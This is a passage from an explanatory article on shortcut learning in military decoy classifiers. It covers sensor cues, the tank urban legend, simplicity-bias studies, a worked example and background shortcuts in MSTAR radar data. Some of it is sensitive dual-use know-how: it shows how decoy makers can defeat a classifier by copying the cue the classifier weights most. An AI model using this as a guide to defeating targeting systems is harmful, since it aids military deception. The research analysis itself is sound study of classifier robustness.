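# Shortcut cues in decoy classifiers and how redesigned decoys defeat them

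## Decoys, classifiers and the cues that separate them from targets

A military decoy is an object or signal that one side makes so that the other will mistake it for a real target. Examples include inflatable tanks, dummy bridges and transmitters that imitate a headquarters. A decoy classifier is a model or algorithm that labels objects detected by a sensor as real targets or decoys. It uses cues, which are measurable properties that differ between targets and decoys, such as a shadow, a heat pattern or a radar return. Decoy makers can study the same properties and make their decoys match real targets. If a classifier depends heavily on one cue, it may label nearly every decoy as real once that cue is gone, even though other detectable differences remain.

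According to the French officer Hémez's *To Survive, Deceive* (2021), armies use decoys to draw fire away from real equipment, use up enemy ammunition that may be expensive and scarce, and mislead reconnaissance about the number and location of units. An enemy who shoots at a decoy also reveals its gun's position. Decoys are usually much cheaper than the equipment they imitate. An imitation tank that also copies heat or radar signatures costs €30,000 to €150,000, while French state auditors put the unit cost of a real Leclerc tank at €15.9 million in 2001. Hémez also cites a US Army computer simulation from the late 1980s in which a force of 28 tanks lost 18.3 percent fewer tanks when it had decoys. More than one decoy per real tank brought no further gain, and four per tank could backfire because the trick became obvious.

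Most classifiers produce a score, which can often be read as the probability that the object is real, and then apply a threshold to turn it into a label. If the classifier labels a decoy as a target, the attacker may waste a munition and reveal a firing position. If it labels a real target as a decoy, the attacker leaves a working tank or missile launcher alone. Moving the threshold makes one error less frequent and the other more frequent. Researchers often summarise this trade-off by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. The decoy detection rate, the share of decoys that the classifier labels as decoys, does not count real targets mislabelled as decoys, so a classifier that labelled everything a decoy would score 100 percent while missing every real target.

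Suppose an object has probability p of being real, destroying a real one is worth V, and the munition costs C. Firing is worthwhile when p × V is greater than C. If the munition costs a tenth of what the target is worth, firing is worthwhile whenever the object has more than a one in ten chance of being real. A decoy can therefore draw fire without being convincing, as long as it keeps p above C/V. When missiles are scarce, C should instead reflect the value of the other target that a wasted missile could have hit.

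### What the sensors record

A visible-light camera records reflected light, so its image shows colour, texture, outline and shadow. A thermal infrared camera records the radiation that surfaces emit, which depends on their temperature and material. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that bare metal emits weakly and reflects much of the infrared radiation that falls on it. A metal vehicle can therefore show less thermal contrast than its temperature would suggest. Radar sends out microwaves and records the echoes, and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along a flight path into an image of the ground. ICEYE, a company that operates radar satellites, writes in *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* that these echoes reveal a target's material, geometry and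 internal structure, and that a decoy that looks like a tank to the eye can appear as something else entirely on radar.

Six cues come up repeatedly in what follows.

| Cue | Sensor | How it can give a decoy away |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Visible light, radar | A flat imitation casts little or no shadow where a tank would cast a large one |
| Seam | Visible light | Joins between panels or inflated sections run where a real hull has none |
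| Uniform heat | Infrared | The whole body sits near one temperature, with no hot engine or exhaust |
| Wrong texture | Visible light | Fabric or plastic reflects light differently from painted steel |
| Absent vehicle tracks | Visible light, radar | A heavy vehicle marks the ground as it arrives; a dummy unloaded from a truck may not |
| Weak radar return | Radar | Fabric and air send back less microwave energy than metal |

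The published support for this list is uneven. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, names texture, shadowing and geometric irregularities as visual flaws that modern imaging can detect, and adds that decoys often lack a convincing heat profile. That paper compiles other people's commentary and contains no measurements. There is some direct evidence of how heat is distributed across real vehicles. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the military and civilian vehicles in a US Army collection of mid-wave infrared video, filmed at ranges of roughly 900 to 5,000 metres, all "show uneven heat distribution". The collection contains no decoys, so it doesn't show whether their heat distribution differs.

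Some cues, such as tracks, lie around the object rather than on it. Hémez notes that radar interferometry, which compares radar images of the same ground, can detect that vehicles have passed. Location can also reveal a decoy. Robitaille recounts that in the 1999 Kosovo war, the Serbian army made some of its decoys less credible by putting them in places without roads or infrastructure.

### Shortcut learning

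A cue can separate targets from decoys in every training image and still have little to do with being a target. Machine-learning researchers call reliance on such a cue shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

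They reach this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on both and fail only when new data differ systematically from the training data. The rule the designers intended still works on such data.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing once position was no longer linked to shape, because it had been using position. At least three rules would have fitted the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels,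 since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures from the same source could have distinguished these rules.

The real cases cited here come from civilian uses, including ordinary photographs, medical scans, written text and résumés. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed on cows elsewhere. Another model appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions. It did badly on scans from new hospitals.

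For decoys, a shortcut cue is one that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes an object a real target, so it can disappear without changing the label. Most of the cues in the table are at least partly shortcuts. Engine heat, for example, can be missing from a real tank with a cold engine and present in a dummy with a heater inside. No camera or radar records combat power directly, so every classifier has to rely on indirect cues. How well it resists decoys depends on how many of these cues it uses and how hard each one is to fake.

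### Accidents of collection and flaws of the decoy

A decoy classifier can pick up shortcut cues from the way its training images were collected or from the decoys themselves. If a team photographs all its decoys in one field and all its real vehicles in another, the grass predicts the label perfectly in those images but is no guide to decoys in general. If the team photographs both in many places, but every decoy has the same even temperature, that temperature is a real difference that holds for those decoys wherever they stand.

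*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction. It calls a misleading correlation sampling-induced if the way people gathered the data created it, and world-induced if it already exists outside the dataset. Its running example is a model that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, that correlation is sampling-induced. The correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds is world-induced because waterbirds spend more time near water, but it can still mislead the model when a landbird appears in front of a lake.

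Both kinds of cue work on a test set drawn from the same collection, and both can disappear. The field cue disappears as soon as somebody points the sensor at a different field, while the even temperature remains until the decoy maker decides to fix it. Photographing in more places therefore weakens the field cue but not the temperature cue, because every additional picture of the same decoys shows the even temperature again and strengthens the correlation.

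Background cues and cues on the object itself also need different tests. A background-only test removes the object from the image and measures the classifier's remaining accuracy. If the classifier still separates decoys from targets when only grass is left, it is relying on the grass. This test would miss uniform heat, because removing the object also removes its heat. Detecting that cue requires a cue-swap test, which changes one cue, holds everything else fixed and measures how far the output moves.

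A redesigned decoy is one whose maker has copied at least one cue that used to distinguish it from real targets. A copied cue is one that redesigned decoys now share with real targets. Some loss of detection is then unavoidable, since the classifier has less information to use. Collapse is a fall in decoy detection far below what the cues not yet copied would still support.

### The tank legend

The most famous story about an accident of data collection involves tanks. In its usual form, the US Army wants a neural network that can find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of them, and find that it sorts the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on new pictures, and it does no better than chance. Eventually somebody notices that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others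 on sunny ones. In a version that the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles told in 2006, the network is a decoy classifier, because it has to distinguish real tanks from plywood cutouts.

The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects retellings going back decades and finds no primary source for any of them. The details also vary. The tanks were photographed on a sunny day in some versions and a cloudy day in others. In other versions, the cue is the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film, and one person remembers a 1984 version about pigeons.

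In 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of artificial intelligence, published what seems to have become the standard version of the tank story, which they called a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he repeated the story in a book the same year. *Detecting Tanks*, a search for the story's origin, considered a much-reused image collection as a possible source but rejected it because the 1992 text ruled it out.

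Two better-documented episodes from the 1960s may be the source of this story. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at the company Philco-Ford built a layered recognition system for tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. He mentioned no failure, and the group's image processing was meant to remove absolute brightness, so the system would have had trouble using differences in weather even if there had been any. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the other episode, a talk he had attended in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. Fredkin told the room that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim, but there is no sign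 that anyone checked.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that the talk was about Kanal's project and that people came to repeat Fredkin's suggestion as fact. This is plausible, though no document links the talk to the project. Classified reports could in theory hide a real failure, but according to the investigation, some trace of it should have been declassified in fifty years.

The same investigation argues that the story exaggerates the danger. It cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 percent on the image collection it was trained on to 36 percent on another, a clear loss but far from total failure. This is a fair point about cues that arise by accident when images are collected, but it is less reassuring about decoys, which, unlike cars, can be redesigned specifically to defeat a classifier.

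### What public evidence exists

A limited search of open publications found no study that trains a classifier on real and decoy vehicles and reports results for each cue. Classified studies of this kind may exist. The closest public studies address related questions in different ways.

In the closest recent study, Wang and colleagues flew a drone over scale models of camouflaged vehicles. The models were a jeep and metal and plastic versions of tanks and missile vehicles. The plastic models are a rough stand-in for decoys, and Wang and colleagues mention distinguishing metallic targets from non-metallic decoys as one use of their polarization camera, which responds to surface material and roughness. Each of the 3,726 samples combines polarization, infrared and multispectral images. Multispectral images record reflected light in many narrow bands. On mean average precision, a score from 0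 to 1 that rewards finding objects and naming them correctly, polarization alone reached 0.772, multispectral 0.757 and infrared 0.731. Combining the detection results from all three raised the score to 0.827.

These numbers compare sensors, each of which records several cues at once, so they cannot show how much of the polarization score depends on texture and how much on outline. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, and the study reports no trial on altered models. The scale models presumably had no running engines, so they lacked the heat cue that matters most in the field. In one example, the infrared detector missed the metal tank.

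An older experiment used full-size decoys. Bergman (1996), in *The Utility of Hyperspectral Data to Detect and Discriminate Actual and Decoy*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, analysed an aerial image of three real Humvees and two inflatable ones on grass at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The sensor split light into 210 channels. There was no trained network. One of the two methods treated each pixel's spectrum x and a reference spectrum t as vectors and measured the angle between them:

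θ = arccos( x·t / (‖x‖ ‖t‖) )

A brighter or darker version of the same spectrum gives the same angle, so the method compares the colour of a surface and ignores its brightness. Bergman counted any spectrum within 0.1 radian of the reference, a little under six degrees, as a match. The two decoys and the real Humvees did not match each other, whether the reference was a real Humvee or a decoy.

The separation is less clean than it looks, because the Humvee references also matched several tanks. Bergman concluded that the signature belonged to the surface paint, "not the vehicle itself". A decoy maker could in principle imitate that paint, and the thesis did not test whether the decoys could still be distinguished if that happened. The sample was also tiny, with only two decoys. One would not stay inflated, and Bergman treated its data as suspect.

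Commentators disagree about whether automation will favour decoys or the systems that detect them. Robitaille expects image recognition to keep getting better at separating real equipment from fakes. Hémez argues that automated processing makes realistic decoys more useful, because they supply every signal the algorithm uses, without raising the doubts a human operator might have. Neither reports a trial of a classifier. In a June 2026 exercise, the Danish Armed Forces tested decoys against ICEYE's satellites, including metal ones designed to mimic the radar echo of real equipment. ICEYE reports that the data helped it refine its recognition models, and quotes a Danish general as saying that radar can distinguish targets day and night. The company has an interest in that conclusion and gives no detection rates.

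## Why one copied cue can undo a classifier

Suppose a classifier scores every object on two cues, heat pattern and shape detail. The heat score is high for objects with the hot engine and cooler hull of a working vehicle, and the shape score is high for objects with the edges and fittings of a real one. Heat averages +1.5 for targets and −1.5 for decoys, while shape averages +0.5 for targets and −0.5 for decoys. Within each class, the two scores vary independently, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1. Heat is the stronger cue because the averages for targets and decoys are three standard deviations apart in heat and only one apart in shape. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

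### The best rule before and after the redesign

If targets and decoys are equally common, the most accurate rule labels an object real whenever its measurements are more probable for a target than for a decoy. For a heat value h, the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities is

½(h + 1.5)² − ½(h − 1.5)² = 3h

The same step for a shape value s gives 1 × s. Since the cues are independent, their contributions add up:

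score = 3h + s, with "real" for scores above 0 and "decoy" for scores below 0

An average target scores 3 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 5, and an average decoy scores −5. The variance of the score is 3² + 1² = 10, so its standard deviation is about 3.16. The threshold at 0 is therefore 5 / 3.16 = 1.58 standard deviations from either average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the rule correctly classifies about 94 percent of targets and the same share of decoys.

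Now the decoy maker copies the heat pattern and changes nothing else. The redesigned decoys average +1.5 in heat and still −0.5 in shape, so their average score is 3 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 4. The classifier labels one a decoy only if its score falls at least 4 / 3.16 = 1.26 standard deviations below that average, which happens 10 percent of the time. The shape cue is as useful as before, and a rule that used shape alone, with its threshold at 0, would still detect 69 percent of the redesigned decoys. The classifier's performance counts as a collapse because its detection rate is so far below that 69 percent.

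The "real" verdicts also lose most of their value. Among 100 targets and 100 original decoys, the rule labels 94 targets and 6 decoys as real, so 94 percent of its "real" verdicts are correct. With redesigned decoys, it labels 94 targets and 90 decoys as real, so only about 51 percent are correct. This drop is not visible in the output. The score is the logarithm of the odds that an object is real, so a score of 4 still means odds of about 55 to 1, or a probability of 98 percent. An attacker who fires whenever p × V is greater than C would shoot at an object with that score even if the munition were worth nearly as much as the target.

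| Rule | Targets labelled real | Original decoys detected | Detected after copying heat | Detected after copying shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × heat + 1 × shape | 94% | 94% | 10% | 90% |
| Heat alone | 93% | 93% | 7% | 93% |
| Shape alone | 69% | 69% | 69% | 31% |

The rule in the top row is the best possible one for the decoys it was built for, and it fails on the redesigned decoys because its weights were fitted to the original ones. The weight of 3 on heat equals the gap between the average target and the average original decoy. When decoys copy the target's heat, that gap disappears and the right weight becomes 0, but the classifier still uses 3. Heat now adds 4.5 points to the average decoy's score, while shape subtracts only 0.5.

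Raising the threshold does not fix the rule. To detect 69 percent of the redesigned decoys, the threshold must rise from 0 to about 5.6, and the rule then mislabels 57 percent of real targets as decoys. The shape-only rule detects the same percentage of decoys while mislabelling 31 percent of real targets. Heat no longer separates the classes, but because it has a weight of 3, it still accounts for nine tenths of the variance in the score, and this noise obscures the shape cue.

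The copy does not have to be good. If the maker copies the heat cue only halfway, so that the decoys average 0 in heat, the rule detects 56 percent of them, which is already worse than using shape alone. By contrast, the rule still detects 90 percent of decoys that match real targets in shape but keep their old heat pattern. A maker who knows which cue the rule weights most therefore has a large advantage over one who has to guess.

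### Networks that drop the weaker cue

The classifier in the example had ideal weights. A trained neural network may have worse ones, because training can make it rely almost entirely on the stronger cue. In the example, a rule that uses only heat is right 93 percent of the time on the original objects, just one percentage point below the best rule, so a normal test would barely show the difference. Against decoys that copy heat, the heat-only rule's detection rate is 7 percent.

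The drop from 10 to 7 percent matters little, but ignoring a cue does more harm when the cue is a good one. Suppose shape were as strong as heat, with averages of +1.5 and −1.5. The best rule would then weight the two cues equally and still detect half of the decoys that copied heat. A network that had learned only heat would detect 7 percent of them, although shape alone could have detected 93 percent.

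Researchers have studied this kind of neglect in laboratory tasks with artificial data and everyday images. None of the experiments in the rest of this section used decoys or military data, so they apply to decoy classifiers only by analogy.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the problem to how classifiers learn. A network trained to separate two classes can rely on any single cue that is sufficient for the dataset. Training does not require it to learn a second cue or to represent what a realistic member of either class looks like.

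In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the extent of simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple rules. Many researchers had credited this bias with making networks work well on new data. Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity. They measured a cue's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. The simplest cue needed one piece, between positive and negative values. In the complex cues, the two classes alternated in five or seven bands, so a boundary needed four or six pieces.

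To find out which cues a trained network used, researchers shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex cues at once had no effect, even in a dataset with 249 complex cues and only one simple cue. When the researchers removed the simple cue from the data, the same kinds of network learned the complex cues and reached 100 percent accuracy with the same number of training examples.

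Each image in a second dataset had a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images perfectly, but all four relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph had no effect on their output. Yet one of these networks could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

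The bias persisted even when the simple cue was less accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise so that the simple cue could give at most 95 percent accuracy, while every complex cue still allowed 100 percent. The networks still used the noisy cue and reached about 95 percent accuracy on new data. Ensembles of independently trained networks also relied on the simplest cue.

Copying a cue into the decoys hurts a classifier more than shuffling the cue does. A network that used only the copied cue would detect almost no decoys, because the cue indicates "real" on every one. A shuffled cue is still correct half the time, so a network that depends on it drops to 50 percent accuracy.

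These results are extreme partly because the datasets are. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that such demonstrations use semi-synthetic data because researchers lack a general definition of a feature, and it supplies a rigorous definition for networks with a single hidden layer. Networks may also be more able to use the photograph than these results suggest. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the pairs of digits and photographs and reports a way of finding networks that do use the photograph, although standard training did not lead to them. The method identifies the most important features by their rank in a spectral analysis of the network.

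### Which cue the network takes up

A decoy maker wants to know in advance which cue a classifier will depend on. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, using pictures of simple coloured objects on a black background. In the training pictures, colour, size, shape and orientation always changed together, so any one of them was enough to identify the class. The test pictures combined cues from different classes. An object might have the colour of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the size of class 3, so the network's answer showed which cue it had been using.

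Three kinds of network, each trained from ten random starting points, relied mainly on colour in every run. Their answers matched the colour cue in nearly 100 percent of test pictures. For two of the three kinds, answers matched every other cue 33 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance with three classes. The third kind, a ResNet, also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

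Scimeca and colleagues explain the order in which networks adopt cues by how large a network each cue requires. They looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue almost without error on the training set. Colour took about 1,200 adjustable parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600, and orientation more than 273,000, the largest size they tried. Networks adopted the cues in the same order. According to the theory they draw on, a network with randomly set parameters is exponentially more likely to implement a simple function than a complex one, so there are far more colour rules than orientation rules for training to find.

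Researchers took networks that already used a particular cue, disturbed their parameters and trained them again. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that had used scale, shape or orientation drifted towards colour.

If decoy classifiers behave the same way, uniform heat is a likely candidate for the dominant cue, because a single measure of temperature variation captures it, while the arrangement of wheels and hatches takes more to describe. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the set of useful cues, scale became dominant and the order of the rest stayed the same. Retraining a classifier on the new decoys could likewise leave it dependent on the next simplest cue, which the decoy maker can then copy too.

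A list of known cues may be incomplete. In a second experiment from the same study, using photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These three cues together could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures like those in training, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had found another cue that nobody had labelled.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises research in which a network's choice of cue depends on both how reliably the cue predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat this choice as a search for the shortest message that describes a rule and corrects its mistakes on the training data. A crude rule is short but needs many corrections, and the corrections grow with the dataset,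 so with enough examples a longer, more accurate rule gives a shorter total message. More data can therefore rule out a trivial shortcut.

Additional data helps only if the shortcut fails on it, so more images of the same evenly heated decoys would not help. Marty and colleagues also find that less data is sometimes safer, because it keeps the network from learning complex but unreliable cues from the surroundings.

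### A proof that the shortcut comes first

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a network can learn a shortcut first, and that the shortcut can then hinder learning of the better cue. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. For each small batch of examples, it calculates which changes to the network's weights would reduce errors on that batch, then makes a small change in that direction.

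Every example in their model is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number helps predict the label without the other. In a decoy version, the two numbers might represent the side of a vehicle that the sun is on and the side that its shadow is on. A real vehicle has them on opposite sides, while a badly painted shadow can fall on the same side as the sun. An observer needs to know both positions to tell the two apart.

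The third number is the shortcut. It agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the training examples, as engine heat might. The exceptions would then be cold tanks and heated dummies. The remaining numbers are noise.

The theorem covers two-layer networks and values of λ that shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. Under these conditions, the network's accuracy tends to 100 percent on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 percent on the exceptions. Redesigned decoys with copied heat are exceptions, so in this model their detection rate tends to zero, even though the sun-and-shadow rule would still identify all of them. This happens after roughly as much training as the same network would need to learn the XOR rule from data without the shortcut.

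According to the proof, the weights for the shortcut and the XOR rule both grow at first in proportion to their current size. The shortcut has a large head start because the third number correlates with the label by itself, while the first two do not. The additional push that the XOR rule receives at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d. Soon the output depends entirely on the shortcut.

The second effect arises because SGD makes smaller corrections on examples the network already classifies correctly and confidently. Once the shortcut classifies nearly all the training examples with a wide margin, the corrections shrink exponentially as the margin grows. Only these corrections could have built up the XOR rule, so the rule stays close to its initial state for the rest of training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a related mechanism from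 earlier theory by Shah and colleagues, in which the push towards the simple cue is steady from step to step while the push towards the complex cue fluctuates.

The picture changes if exceptions are common enough. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the XOR rule could overtake the shortcut after about 500 steps. They also derived an idealised growth rate for the XOR rule in a single unit:

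R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

R is about 0.40 with one exception in ten examples, 0.09 with one in a hundred, and 0.014 with one in a thousand. The time the better rule needs to catch up is inversely proportional to R, apart from a slowly changing factor, so it grows very quickly as exceptions become rarer. If every real tank in the training set has a warm engine and every decoy is cold, there are no exceptions.

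*When Data Imbalance Helps* describes how the same process can help. Once a model has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce little further correction, so the few exceptions account for a larger share of what remains. In capable models this can be enough to overcome the bias, but it is not guaranteed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that very large networks may instead memorise the exceptions one by one without learning the cue that explains them.

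In the simulations, the network kept the shortcut even when the better rule became dominant. Its units split into separate groups, some used for the XOR rule and others still for the shortcut. A classifier that has learned a robust cue may therefore still depend partly on the fragile one. The theorem concerns a small network with binary inputs and a fresh batch of data at every step, so how far it applies to larger networks and real images is an open question.

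### Where the shortcut sits in the network

Image networks process a picture in layers. If a shortcut were confined to one layer, engineers could look for it there. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested for this by training different parts of the same network on different data.

The experiments used three image collections, each in clean and skewed versions. One skewed collection had a handwritten digit that matched the label blended into the corner of small everyday photographs. Another put waterbirds and landbirds on matching backgrounds, and the third linked hair colour to gender in celebrity portraits. In the more heavily skewed versions, 127 of every 128 images contained the shortcut. The increase in errors on clean test images varied greatly with the type of network. With the more visible digits, the error rate rose from 7.2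 to 52.4 percent for VGG-11, an older design, and from 1.9 to 11.6 percent for ConvNeXt-T, a modern one.

Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks and trained some on skewed images and the others on clean ones, side by side, so that the data were the only difference. No single block explained the whole increase in errors. The blocks before the last one mostly encoded the shortcut, though exactly where depended on the dataset and the design. Most of what the study calls forgetting, when the network stops using the cues that would work on clean data, happened in the last block.

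When the last block was trained on clean images and the earlier blocks on skewed ones, 67 to 88 percent of the additional errors disappeared, depending on the dataset and the network. The earlier blocks had evidently kept most of the information needed for a correct answer. When only the last block was trained on skewed images, the network made at most 18 percent of the additional errors and usually close to none. The last block discards other information only when the earlier blocks supply a strong shortcut.

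This fits the two-cue example better than the idea that the network cannot detect the weaker cue. In that example, the shape measurement was also available throughout, and the classifier failed because of the weight it received in the final sum. These networks were pretrained on general photographs, which probably gave them useful cues that a classifier trained from scratch on a few thousand infrared images might lack.

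### Texture against shape

The best-known experiments on competing cues concern texture and shape, both of which can reveal a decoy. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to human volunteers and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image network. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

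When people named one of the two categories, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1 percent of the time and otherwise chose the one that matched the texture. The other networks also favoured texture, though AlexNet chose it only 57 percent of the time.

The training data was a major reason networks relied on texture. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape, had the right answer among its top five predictions for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs, so texture was a good cue in that collection. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these pictures, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10 percent. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81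 percent of cases where shape and texture conflicted.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the general claim and argue that the repainted images favoured texture over shape. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, and it brought colours and bits of outline with it. The human volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

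Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away texture, turned pictures grey, or cut them into squares and shuffled the squares. A grid of nine squares disrupts the overall shape, and a finer grid of 36 also destroys local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy without texture and 83 percent without overall shape, but only 28 percent without local shape. People kept 76 percent without local shape, and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62 percent, so the weakness was not built into the network's design. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters weaken a cue without removing it completely, and that shuffling the squares creates artificial edges.

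Removing a cue and contradicting it are different tests, as the two-cue example shows. If the heat reading is missing and the classifier receives 0 for every object, the score 3h + s reduces to s, and the rule still detects 69 percent of decoys. If the heat reading is present but copied, the same rule detects 10 percent. A classifier can therefore look robust when a cue is removed and still fail when a decoy maker fakes it. Even if Burgert and colleagues are right about what networks rely on in ordinary photographs, the older conflict design is closer to what a redesigned decoy does.

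But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the conflict images are hard to recognise at all. When networks could choose from their full range of labels, they gave the shape category for 4 percent of the images on average and the texture category for 21 percent, so most of their answers matched neither. The usual score hides this because it is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 percent of shapes and 20 percent of textures.

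Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture, and scored networks by how high the correct label ranked among all their guesses. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. Larger models trained on huge image collections preferred shape. Networks that made more use of both cues were also more accurate on ordinary photographs, which suggests that better classifiers tend to use more of the available evidence. Because the new images present one cue at a time, the test does not measure what a network does when the cues disagree.

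Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard image networks still mostly follow texture on a new set of conflict images, and that training with language guidance moves them towards shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether newer networks can separate an object from its background by shape, and found that randomising the textures made no difference in several models. Whether a network depends on texture seems to vary with its design, its training and how researchers test it, so a result for one classifier is a poor guide to another.

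The cues a model relies on also vary with the type of image. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on medical scans and on aerial and satellite pictures, the models for medical scans relied more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite pictures relied most on texture. Decoys are often photographed from above, so one with a realistic surface could fool a classifier that relies on texture. But many of the categories in those aerial collections, such as fields and residential areas, are little more than textures, while a single vehicle has a distinct shape, so a vehicle classifier may rely less on texture.

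## Radar vehicle recognition that reads the background

The most thoroughly measured shortcut in military data is the ground around the vehicle. Networks can often identify a vehicle in a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image even after researchers black it out, because the ground beside it predicts its type. All the vehicles in these collections are real and the networks sort them by type, so the experiments test target recognition rather than decoy detection. Networks can learn the same shortcut in any decoy trial that images a few objects at a few sites.

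### Ten vehicles on shared grass

Most of the evidence comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of airborne synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images that two US military research agencies released in the 1990s. Its standard test covers ten types of vehicle: two tanks, four armoured personnel carriers, an artillery vehicle, an air-defence vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), more than half of studies of SAR target recognition still use MSTAR.

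Each image is a small square with a bright vehicle in the middle and a dark shadow behind it, where the vehicle blocked the radar beam. The rest is clutter, the radar term for echoes from the surrounding ground and vegetation. In the standard test, researchers train a network on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. The surroundings look almost the same at both angles. MSTAR covers three grasslands, but Liu and colleagues note that most of the public images come from a single location.

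If every vehicle had stood on identical grass, the grass would reveal nothing about its type. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and water content of vegetation all affect its echoes. They found that the clutter differs from one vehicle type to the next, and that it does so in the same way in the training and test images. Perhaps each vehicle stayed in one spot while the aircraft circled it, or the crew imaged different vehicles on different days. Nobody outside the project can check, because the relevant details of the collection are not public, as Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*

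### Two decades of masking experiments

The problem was known long before today's networks. According to Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by using clutter that the training and test images shared. The 2004 paper compared MSTAR with a collection from the British company QinetiQ, in which the vehicles were off-centre and the clutter was stronger. Schumacher and colleagues warned against assuming that MSTAR scores would hold in real conditions.

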